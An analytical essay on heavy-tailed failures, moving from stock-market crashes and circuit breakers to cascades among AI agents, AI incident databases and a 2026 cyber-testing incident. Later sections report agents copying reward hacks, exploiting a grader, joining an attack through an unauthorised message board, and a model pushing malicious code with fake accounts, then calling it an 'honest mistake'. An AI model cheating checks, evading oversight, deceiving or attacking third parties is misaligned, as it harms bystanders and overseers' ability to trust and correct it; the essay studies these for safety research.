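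Whether outliers appear depends on how one measures a fall. Sornette finds none in the daily returns of the Dow Jones index, which follow a power law with a tail index of about 3. They appear only when he adds up consecutive losses into drawdowns. He writes of the usual daily measure that "by cutting the mammoth in pieces, we only observe mice." Counting war deaths by year instead of by war can split up a large event in the same way. Drawdowns calculated from closing prices miss most of a crash that reverses before the end of the day, as the Flash Crash did.

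The largest drawdown in the Dow Jones record is the crash of October 1987, when the index fell 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and 22.6% on four consecutive trading days, or about 31% in total. Johansen and Sornette fitted an exponential curve to daily losses. On that curve, if each day were independent, the chance of the first three falls together would be about 1 in 28 million, without counting the much larger fourth. They conclude that losses briefly become linked, so that one day's fall causes more selling the next.

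Sornette lists several ways this can happen. Portfolio insurance programs sell as prices fall to limit an investor's losses, and traders who have sold options may have to do the same to protect themselves. Others sell because prices have been falling or because everyone else is selling. Two-thirds of the outliers were crashes that followed a bubble, in which similar feedback had pushed prices up. But *Origin of Crashes in 3 US stock markets* classifies some outliers as shocks triggered by events outside the market, so feedback within the market does not always cause an unusually large fall.

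The calculation for 1987 exaggerates how unusual the crash was, because daily losses have a heavier tail than an exponential. On the fitted exponential, a one-day fall of 22.6% is nearly 500 million times rarer than a fall of 10%. On a power law with an index of 3, it is only about 12 times rarer. Johansen and Sornette show that if daily changes have a heavy tail, drawdowns do too, even when the days are independent. So a curve that fits the ordinary 98% of drawdowns may be wrong for the rest. However, they also checked their result against artificial price data, and the largest falls still stood out.

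Another possible explanation is that markets go through calm and turbulent periods. Fuentes, Gerig and Vicente (2009), in *Universal Behavior of Extreme Price Movements in Stock Markets*, let the typical size of price changes vary slowly over time and found that a single curve then accounted for both ordinary and extreme changes. If the typical daily loss had been three times its usual size in October 1987, the chance of those first three falls would have been about 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 28 million. Fuentes and colleagues studied price changes rather than drawdowns, so their result doesn't refute the claim about outliers, but it shows that several bad days can occur in a row without each one causing the next.

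### How circuit breakers change the tail

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or slows trading when prices move too far or too fast. During a pause, programs can't respond to each new price with another sale, and buyers have time to return. In the terms used for blackouts, the pause lowers the branching factor. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, so that traders place their orders together instead of competing to trade first. The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause is strong evidence that pauses help, though it is only one case and the low prices were already attracting buyers.

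Pausing trading on one exchange can also send the selling to others. The New York Stock Exchange had price limits that switched a share from automatic trading to a slower manual auction. CME Group reported that shares of Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture reached these limits on 6 May but kept falling, because brokers' systems sent the orders to other venues that may have had fewer buyers.

Circuit breakers also change what can be learned from the record of past falls. Suppose 1,000 market falls of at least 1% follow a power law with a tail index of 3. Without a breaker, about 125 would reach 2%, eight would reach 5% and one would reach 10%. A breaker that always stopped falls at 5% would hold the eight largest there and leave the rest unchanged. Now suppose the breaker fails once, because the selling moves to another market, and that fall reaches 20%. The record then contains seven falls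 of 5%, one of 20%, and a gap between them where the curve would otherwise be continuous. The smaller falls provide no information about how often the breaker fails.

Soon after the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on limits that would pause trading in individual shares. Large disruptions continued despite the new rules. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the assets they held. Braun and colleagues cite research showing that the number of large one-minute price movements in American shares fell only slightly between 2001 and 2013, while movements that hit many shares at once became more important.

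Exchanges can also limit the damage by cancelling trades afterward, as they did with some trades from 6 May. The losses that remain after cancellations understate how far the market fell while the programs were trading.

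## Faults that spread through networks of AI agents

Trading programs follow rules that people wrote in advance, while AI agents built on language models do a much wider range of work, including planning, writing code and operating other software. They often pass their results to other agents, which may build on a mistake without noticing it. A cascade among such agents is one wrong state, message or act, together with all the later errors that depend on it. For example, one agent might misread a supplier's price, and others might then put that price in a budget and place an order.

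In experiments from 2026, some faults died out, some spread gradually, and some suddenly affected most of a network. The outcome depended heavily on which model the agents ran and how many other agents each one could see. None of the experiments produced a severity curve for harm.

### Errors within one agent's work

Even a single agent's errors can cascade, because its later steps depend on its earlier ones. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, ran 22 experiments to test whether these errors behave like avalanches in a sandpile. The tasks included logic puzzles, customer service for a shop and an airline, and research questions. At each step, the researchers worked out what the agent's actions implied about the state of the task and compared that with the true state. A cascade began when the error rose above a fixed threshold and ended when it fell back, and its size was the sum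 of the errors in between.

This method doesn't show that one error caused the next, so it counts two unrelated errors in a row as one cascade and may count an error with a delayed effect as two cascades.

In the shop tasks, errors clustered more than they would if each step failed independently. A lognormal and a power law with an upper cutoff both fit the cascade sizes better than a pure power law. In the puzzles, the largest cascade grew from 7 to 490 as the runs became longer. The largest avalanche in a sandpile also grows with the size of the table, but the puzzle result could arise simply because an agent stayed wrong until the end of each run.

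The small errors predicted failure only weakly. When the researchers deliberately put the puzzle-solving agents under stress, the amount of stress distinguished a run that collapsed from one that didn't 98% of the time. In the shop tasks, naturally arising signs of stress did so only 62% of the time, about as well as the difficulty of the task did. Agents also kept taking valid actions after their picture of the task had become wrong, so a log of invalid actions would miss some cascades. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support "a universal or sharply defined critical regime".

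Even if single agents were close to a critical point, a group of them might not be. In *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents*, Bessone and Plantec (2026) simulated 256 much simpler agents that switched lights on and off in response to their neighbours. Near-critical behaviour inside each agent was not enough to produce avalanches of every size in the group, because the avalanches also depended on how the agents were connected.

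### Power laws in the activity of groups

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) found heavy tails in groups of language-model agents. They gave groups of 8 to 512 agents, all running the same model, tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. For each claim that started a line of work, they counted the later steps in which agents delegated part of the work or revised, contradicted or merged claims.

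These counts measure activity rather than error. A correct claim can start a long discussion, while a false claim may produce almost no activity if all the agents accept it at once.

The researchers compared four curves, and a power law with an exponential cutoff fit better than a pure power law or a lognormal. The tail index for the total number of steps was 1.22. If the power law had continued at the same slope without a cutoff, about 240 of the roughly 123,400 cascades with at least eight steps would have been larger than the largest one observed, which had 1,320 steps. For delegation alone, the fit started at five steps and the cutoff was between 15 and 61, depending on the task and how the agents were connected, so the power law covered at most slightly more than a tenfold range of sizes.

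The largest cascade grew, on average, roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so 64 times as many agents would produce a largest cascade about 34 times as big. However, the researchers also gave larger groups more work. They attribute the heavy tail to reinforcement, the agents' preference for working on claims that have already attracted attention, which can produce a power law even if the agents make no errors.

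Very large cascades were still associated with failure. Of the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones.

### Gradual spread and sudden jumps

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied networks of 1,000 agents that all ran the same small model. Some randomly chosen agents began by sharing a political post. In each round, the other agents learned how many of the accounts they followed had shared it and decided whether to share it too, until no new agents did. Sharing a post isn't an error, but a false claim could spread in the same way.

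When agents had an average of two contacts, the final number of sharers rose smoothly with the number of starters for three of the four posts. When they had an average of five, the number of sharers jumped from a small part of the network to most of it once the number of starters passed a tipping point. That point was between 6% and 21% of the network, depending on the post.

The fourth post, which supported gun ownership, jumped even when agents had only two contacts on average. With 1.6% of agents as starters, it reached 73% of agents. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time when one of those contacts had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

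All these agents ran the same model, so the differences came from the post and the network. A company that tested its agents in a sparse network and saw only small cascades could not assume that a denser network would be safe.

Baumann and Starnini could nevertheless predict most of the cascades, including the jumps, from tests of single agents. They asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. If f₁ is the chance that an agent shares the post when one contact has shared it, f₂ the chance when two have, and so on, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

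1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

With a 10% chance each time, five exposures bring the total to 41%.

The predictions failed when the researchers used only the fraction of contacts that had shared a post, not the number. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Prediction would also be harder in practice, because these agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers.

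### Cheating that passes between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that misconduct spreads. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, and registered the plan for each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

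When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw the system accept a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

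These results show contagion, but they don't give a branching factor, which is the average number of further cheats that one cheat causes. In that first round, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen a cheat. Of the agents Vaid had not planted, these neighbours made up at most 3%, but 11% cheated, so most of the early cheats were not copies. A separate experiment suggests one reason. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, though they had seen no one else cheat.

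The 44% figure is also not enough to tell whether cheating would keep spreading. If each cheater had six neighbours who had seen no other cheat, and 44% of them copied it, the branching factor would be about 2.6 and cheating would keep growing. If five of the six were already cheating, only one could still copy the cheat, so the branching factor would be at most 0.44 and cheating would die out.

Estimating the distribution of cascade sizes would require many separate outbreaks, and Vaid had 12 networks. Whether agents cheated also depended heavily on the programming problem. About a third of the agents in these networks worked on a different problem, and none of them cheated. If many of the agents without a cheating neighbour came from this group, the comparison of 44% with 2% exaggerates the effect of having one.

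Other experiments have similar limits. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases where they took over work already heading towards such an action. The researchers constructed that earlier work themselves, and they state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a model of spread to networks of only five agents, which are far too small for the distribution of cascade sizes to have a tail.

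*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead agents to pass them on. As with failures in a power grid, such an idea tends to keep spreading only if each agent passes it to more than one other on average, and that average can fall as the idea spreads. In teams of six coding agents, ideas that spread well from the original agent often failed to spread further when another agent had to pass them on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that a malicious instruction spread much more widely among simulated personal assistants, reaching 60% to 80% of them in the larger simulations.

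### Two outbreaks in larger groups

In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. According to Import AI (2026), they had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, a way to exploit it had spread through a shared library of accepted proofs, and the grader had accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that only 14% of the agents cheated. The failure therefore looks much larger when measured by the share of remaining problems affected than by the share of agents that cheated.

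The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also spread between agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the key period, over 90% took part.

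That figure probably overstates how easily an ordinary agent would join. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The figure also comes from a single event, so it can't show how often smaller or larger outbreaks occur.

If a fault spreads to nearly every agent in a connected group, the size of the outbreak depends mainly on the size of the group. Companies run groups of many sizes, so records pooled across companies could show a continuous curve of outbreak sizes even if each outbreak reached every agent in its group. This is an inference, similar to the idea that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do.

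### When copies of one model fail together

Agents can also fail at the same time without communicating, because many of them are copies of one model. Suppose 100 agents face the same task and each has a 1% chance of failing. On average one agent fails, but the table shows how much the chance of many failing at once depends on how many agents share a model. It assumes that copies of a model always fail together and that different models fail independently.

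| Agents | At least 1 fails | At least 10 fail | At least 20 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different models | 63% | 1 in 13 million | Practically never | Practically never |
| 10 models with 10 copies each | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | Practically never |
| 100 copies of one model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row is the clearest example of the gap hypothesis, because everything fails together 1% of the time and nothing fails otherwise. It resembles the simulated power grids in which all overloaded lines failed at once, except that here no failure causes another. An engineer who estimated the branching factor by counting the failures that followed each failure would get zero and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

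Real copies fall between the first row and the last. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies can respond differently to the same input, as they did in Baumann and Starnini's tests. On other inputs, they agree almost completely. All 78 of Vaid's agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated after seeing three accepted cheats, compared with 68% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra. All 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test after seeing an accepted cheat.

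These results show how copies respond to inputs that researchers designed, not how often copies fail together in ordinary use. If inputs that cause only some copies to fail are common, they could fill in the middle of the severity curve. If most inputs cause either nearly all copies or none to fail, the curve would have a gap there.

Anderson describes how this could happen outside an experiment. Many agents at an AI company may work in the same code repository, and something in it could lead all of them to misbehave. Anderson therefore recommends that the AI systems monitoring the agents come from a different model family than the agents, since a copy of the agents' own model might miss the same problem.

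### What might keep failures small

Using several models in a network should make it harder for a fault to reach every agent, but this is mostly an inference from tests of one model at a time. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses if their training was similar.

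Direct evidence shows that warnings help. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection against the ideas they tested. But the timing of a warning matters. In one of Vaid's team experiments, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 20% if the system had not labelled the cheat.

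Checking agents' work may not stop cheating from spreading if the rejected work stays visible. In Vaid's study, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Removing rejected work might prevent this, but Vaid did not test it.

These studies did not test human checkpoints. A person who must approve each step could stop a cascade early, as a pause in trading can. But Anthropic warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The false proofs in the DeepMind experiment took 27 minutes to spread, so someone who checked hourly might have seen 37 honest solutions at one check and 71 apparent solutions at the next.

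Limiting what agents are allowed to do could reduce the damage even when nobody notices the fault in time. If each agent can spend at most $10,000, a mistake by one agent costs no more than that. But 100 copies that make the same mistake could still lose $1 million, so the group also needs a combined spending limit.

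## What public databases of AI incidents show about severity

The experiments with AI agents measured how faults spread, not how much damage they do. The main evidence about damage outside the laboratory comes from a few public databases that collect news reports about AI going wrong. Most of the incidents in them are minor, which fits both the single-tail hypothesis and the gap hypothesis, and so far the databases provide almost no evidence for one over the other.

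### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a news story or other report to the AI Incident Database. Its editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from this database and uses a language model to label each one by cause, type of risk and severity, based on the reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

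The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that automatically finds and groups news reports. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, excluded it from their study of 499 incidents because it is curated automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection. They merged duplicates and removed OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to any actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

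The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) sorts events into five levels. Events that could plausibly have led to harm are hazards or serious hazards. Events that did lead to harm are incidents, serious incidents or disasters. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. The levels have no numerical thresholds for deaths or dollars, so counting the events at each level does not produce an exceedance curve.

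### Why severity scores are not sizes

The MIT tracker gives each incident a score from 1 to 5 in each of 13 categories of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published definitions of the levels for a survey of experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the categories have numerical limits that matter here:

| Score | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
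|---|---|---|
| 1 (negligible) | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2 (minor) | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 (substantial) | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 (severe) | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale's levels are uneven. A plane crash that kills 100 people and a disaster that kills 900,000 both score 4, while a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels. The scale also stops at 5, as the nuclear scale stops at 7, so everything from 1 million deaths to human extinction gets the same score.

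Suppose that 99 of 100 fatal incidents score 3 and one scores 4. Putting these scores into the formula for the tail index, with 3 as the threshold, gives about 350, which would make much more severe incidents seem impossible. But by the definitions of the levels, one fatal incident in 100 killed at least 100 people, which matches a power law with an index of 1. The limits of each level therefore give a few points on the exceedance curve. For deaths, these are at 1, 100 and 1 million, but curves with and without a gap can pass through all three.

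Scores in different categories are not comparable either. Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. A chart of each incident's highest score in any category therefore mixes several scales.

The language model's scores are also sometimes wrong. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a score one or two points away from what a person would give. But human raters agreed with one another only moderately when they judged incidents involving injuries from autonomous vehicles in a small comparison in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and a language model's ratings matched theirs at least as well.

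Scoring errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few real cases. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents that the tracker had scored by June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had a score of 1 and ten had a score of 5. If the definitions in the table apply, each of those ten incidents cost at least $100 billion, in the same range as the Fukushima disaster. I find that hard to believe, unless the model counted things like a fall in a company's market value. If the model wrongly gave the top score to 1% of incidents, those errors alone would produce about 15 top scores.

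### What the scores show so far

Each incident had three scores for each of ten kinds of harm, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model inferred from the description. Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five levels, rather than treating the scores as sizes, and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread. Environmental harm was the most concentrated, followed by damage to infrastructure. The researchers suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer examination.

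However, one of the two main indices used by Giudici and colleagues is also high when nearly every incident is harmless. It reaches its highest possible value for this data, about 0.462, when all incidents have the same score for direct, indirect and inferred harm. It was 0.461 for environmental harm, where nearly all incidents were scored "negligible". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident with a direct environmental score above 1. Environmental harm tops the ranking because the recorded incidents caused almost none. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

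The finding that 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents were negligible or minor is also weak evidence of how often these vehicles hurt people, because the rating measures impact on national security. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* covers 75 incidents, of which 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. The three substantial cases were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 are not among them, although both would score 3 for physical harm on MIT's scale.

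### A power law for news coverage

The heavy tail that Zhang and colleagues found in their much larger RiskNet dataset was in the number of news reports per incident. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, the average was 4.9, and the most reported incident had 151.

News coverage is a poor measure of harm. The AI Incident Database's page for the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, *Incident 3*, has 19 reports, though the crash killed 189 people. The same page links to a Tesla crash that killed one driver, which has 29 reports, and to an alleged near miss between two self-driving prototypes, which has 12.

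The shape of RiskNet's curve also depends on how the software decides that two reports describe the same event. Zhang and colleagues first merged reports through chains of matches, which put more than 260,000 of the 264,776 reports into one "incident." They then required every report in a group to match every other. In a test on 351 known incidents, this stricter method produced 476 groups, so it splits some events. It also compares each report with only the 150 most similar ones from each of two searches, which may be why the largest group has 151 reports.

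### How the record differs from what happened

Even with perfect scores, the databases would contain only what someone noticed and reported. A rare check is possible in California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must report collisions to the state within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month. The two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell to nearly zero while press coverage jumped.

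If journalists cover large disasters more reliably than small ones, the tail will look too heavy. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents have been fatal, and ten of them killed at least 100 people, as a tail index of 1 predicts. If the press reports all ten but only a tenth of the others, the database will contain 109 incidents, and the large ones will make up 9% of them instead of 1%. An analyst would estimate an index of about 0.52 and extrapolate that a fatal incident has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of killing at least a million people, instead of 1 in a million.

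Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations that provide or use the AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents. The researchers also compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing.

Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded, since an AI error that someone catches in time rarely makes the news. The valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse two years before Three Mile Island would probably not have appeared in a database of this kind. Near misses that do appear can be hard to separate from real harm. In an older set of labels in the AI Incident Database, "severe" covers events in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". Someone could use this label to look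 for precursors, but not to draw a curve of actual harm.

Incident databases list events, so they are poor at recording harm that builds up slowly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that its scale does not capture diffuse harms such as job losses. Some records combine many events or many victims. One entry in the AI Incident Database is a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes, and one in Allmendinger and colleagues' data covers changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. Combining several crashes into one record makes the largest event bigger and removes small ones, which flattens the severity curve.

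The amount and type of AI in use also keep changing. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database has 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents from those years. Incidents per month stayed roughly flat and incidents per mile fell, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance. For most other uses of AI, nobody knows the equivalent of miles driven. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This could mean that AI became more dangerous, that people used it more or that journalists paid more attention.

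The mix of incidents has also shifted. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share of incidents that people caused deliberately rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A curve fitted to the whole record would therefore combine faked videos with older failures of robots and cars. It would reflect little about AI agents that control large sums of money or important infrastructure, because few existed for most of the period.

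### Do the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count?

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. In both cases, faulty sensor data caused an automated system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, far more than any car crash in the databases.

It is debatable whether the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were AI incidents. The AI Incident Database lists the first crash as Incident 3, but an annotator noted there that it is unclear whether MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, used machine learning or just sophisticated rules. The database includes the second crash only as an unreviewed "variant" of the first.

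The OECD monitor includes both Boeing 737 Max crashes at least twice, in *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) and *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020). The first classifies MCAS as an AI system because it makes automated decisions based on sensor data, which is also true of a thermostat.

This decision can greatly change the estimated tail. Suppose a database contains 100 other fatal incidents, each with fewer than 100 deaths. If an analyst uses a power law to extrapolate from the share of fatal incidents with at least 100 deaths, the estimated chance that a fatal incident kills at least a million people is the cube of that share, because a million is 100 cubed.

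| Treatment of the two crashes | Fatal incidents | Incidents with at least 100 deaths | Estimated tail index | Estimated chance that a fatal incident kills a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100 | 0 | None | None |
| One record | 101 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two records | 102 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 in 130,000 |

Splitting one record into two makes a million-death incident seem almost eight times as likely. An undetected duplicate would have the same effect. Leaving the crashes out removes all the evidence above 100 deaths.

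### What 100 fatal incidents could show

If these problems were solved and a database contained an accurate death toll for 100 fatal AI incidents, how much would it help in choosing between the two hypotheses?

In one version of the single-tail hypothesis, deaths per incident follow a power law with an index of 1, starting at one death. One fatal incident in a million would then kill at least a million people. Among 100 fatal incidents, we should expect 0.0001 of that size and one that kills at least 100 people. Under a strict version of the gap hypothesis, there are no incidents between 100 deaths and a catastrophe.

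The absence so far of an AI incident with a million deaths is almost no evidence for or against a gap. The probability of this outcome is 99.99% under the single-tail hypothesis and at most 100% under the gap hypothesis, so it favours a gap by a factor of at most 1.0001.

The middle of the curve is more informative. If the single-tail hypothesis is true, the chance that none of the 100 incidents kills at least 100 people is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. If the gap hypothesis is true, that chance is at most 100%, so this outcome would favour a gap by at most 2.7 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would raise the probability of a gap to no more than 73%.

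That result depends heavily on the tail index, which the single-tail hypothesis does not specify:

| Tail index | Expected incidents with at least 100 deaths | Expected incidents with at least 1 million deaths | Most that a record with no incident above 100 deaths can favour a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.006 | 58 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 1.1 to 1 |

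If AI incidents had a tail as heavy as those of wars and epidemics, 100 fatal incidents with no large one among them would be strong evidence against a continuous curve. If the tail were thinner, with an index of 1.5, the same record would be almost no evidence. A longer record would be stronger evidence. With an index of 1, 300 fatal incidents, none with 100 or more deaths, would favour a gap over a continuous curve by up to 20 to 1, but they would favour a thin tail with no catastrophe at the end just as strongly.

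The result also depends on whether the Lion Air crash counts as an AI incident. If it does, the record contains an incident with more than 100 deaths, and the strict gap hypothesis is false. But few people who expect a sudden takeover would change their minds, since MCAS, the plane's flight control software, was badly designed but did not knowingly work against its operators.

### Better data, and what the law requires

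The simplest improvement would be to record deaths, dollars and people affected as numbers, with a range where sources disagree. The MIT data already include fields for numbers of people, and researchers could try fitting a distribution to those instead of to the scores. Insurers' claims could add financial losses that the press never reports. Each event would also need a single identifier and a label for its cause, and editors would have to decide what counts as AI before they know how many people died. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that current databases are hard to combine because they differ so much in structure and detail.

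Calculating incident rates requires a measure of use, such as miles driven or tasks completed. Companies also need a reason to report near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents to include events that could have caused harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses. Near-miss reports would be most useful with separate scores for the harm done and the harm that was likely if nobody had intervened.

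Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For the systems it covers, the rule should produce a count of fatal incidents that doesn't depend on journalists. But providers don't have to tell the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so outside researchers may never see the individual reports. The rule also leaves out minor incidents and near misses, so data for the lower part of the curve would still have to come from the press.

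California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model or by the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

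Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. The developer must report the deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. People who disagree about takeover most need evidence of these events, and ordinary incident databases are likely to miss them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. If the summary gives only the number of reports, it could show whether such deception is becoming more common, but not how close any of the models came to doing serious harm.

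## Misbehaviour by AI agents that caused little harm

A fair test of the gap hypothesis needs incidents in which AI systems acted against the people in charge of them. In one such incident, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, attacked a real software project during a test in Britain. The attack failed and did no known damage, so it barely counts in a record of harm. Whether we can learn anything about a catastrophe from it depends on how we score such a failure and on why later models seem to behave better.

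### The attack and its replays

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

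In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get into the target network through an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer spotted the problem, the model called the code an "honest mistake" and tried to add it again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never accepted it. AISI found no resulting harm but thought several cases had come close to causing it, because the only protection was that people were paying attention.

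Some of the test's instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed agents towards forbidden ones. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) checked whether that belief explained the attack. During long tasks, models work from a summary of their work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the situation.

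With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three in 25. Several other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. This mismatch between answers and actions depends somewhat on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

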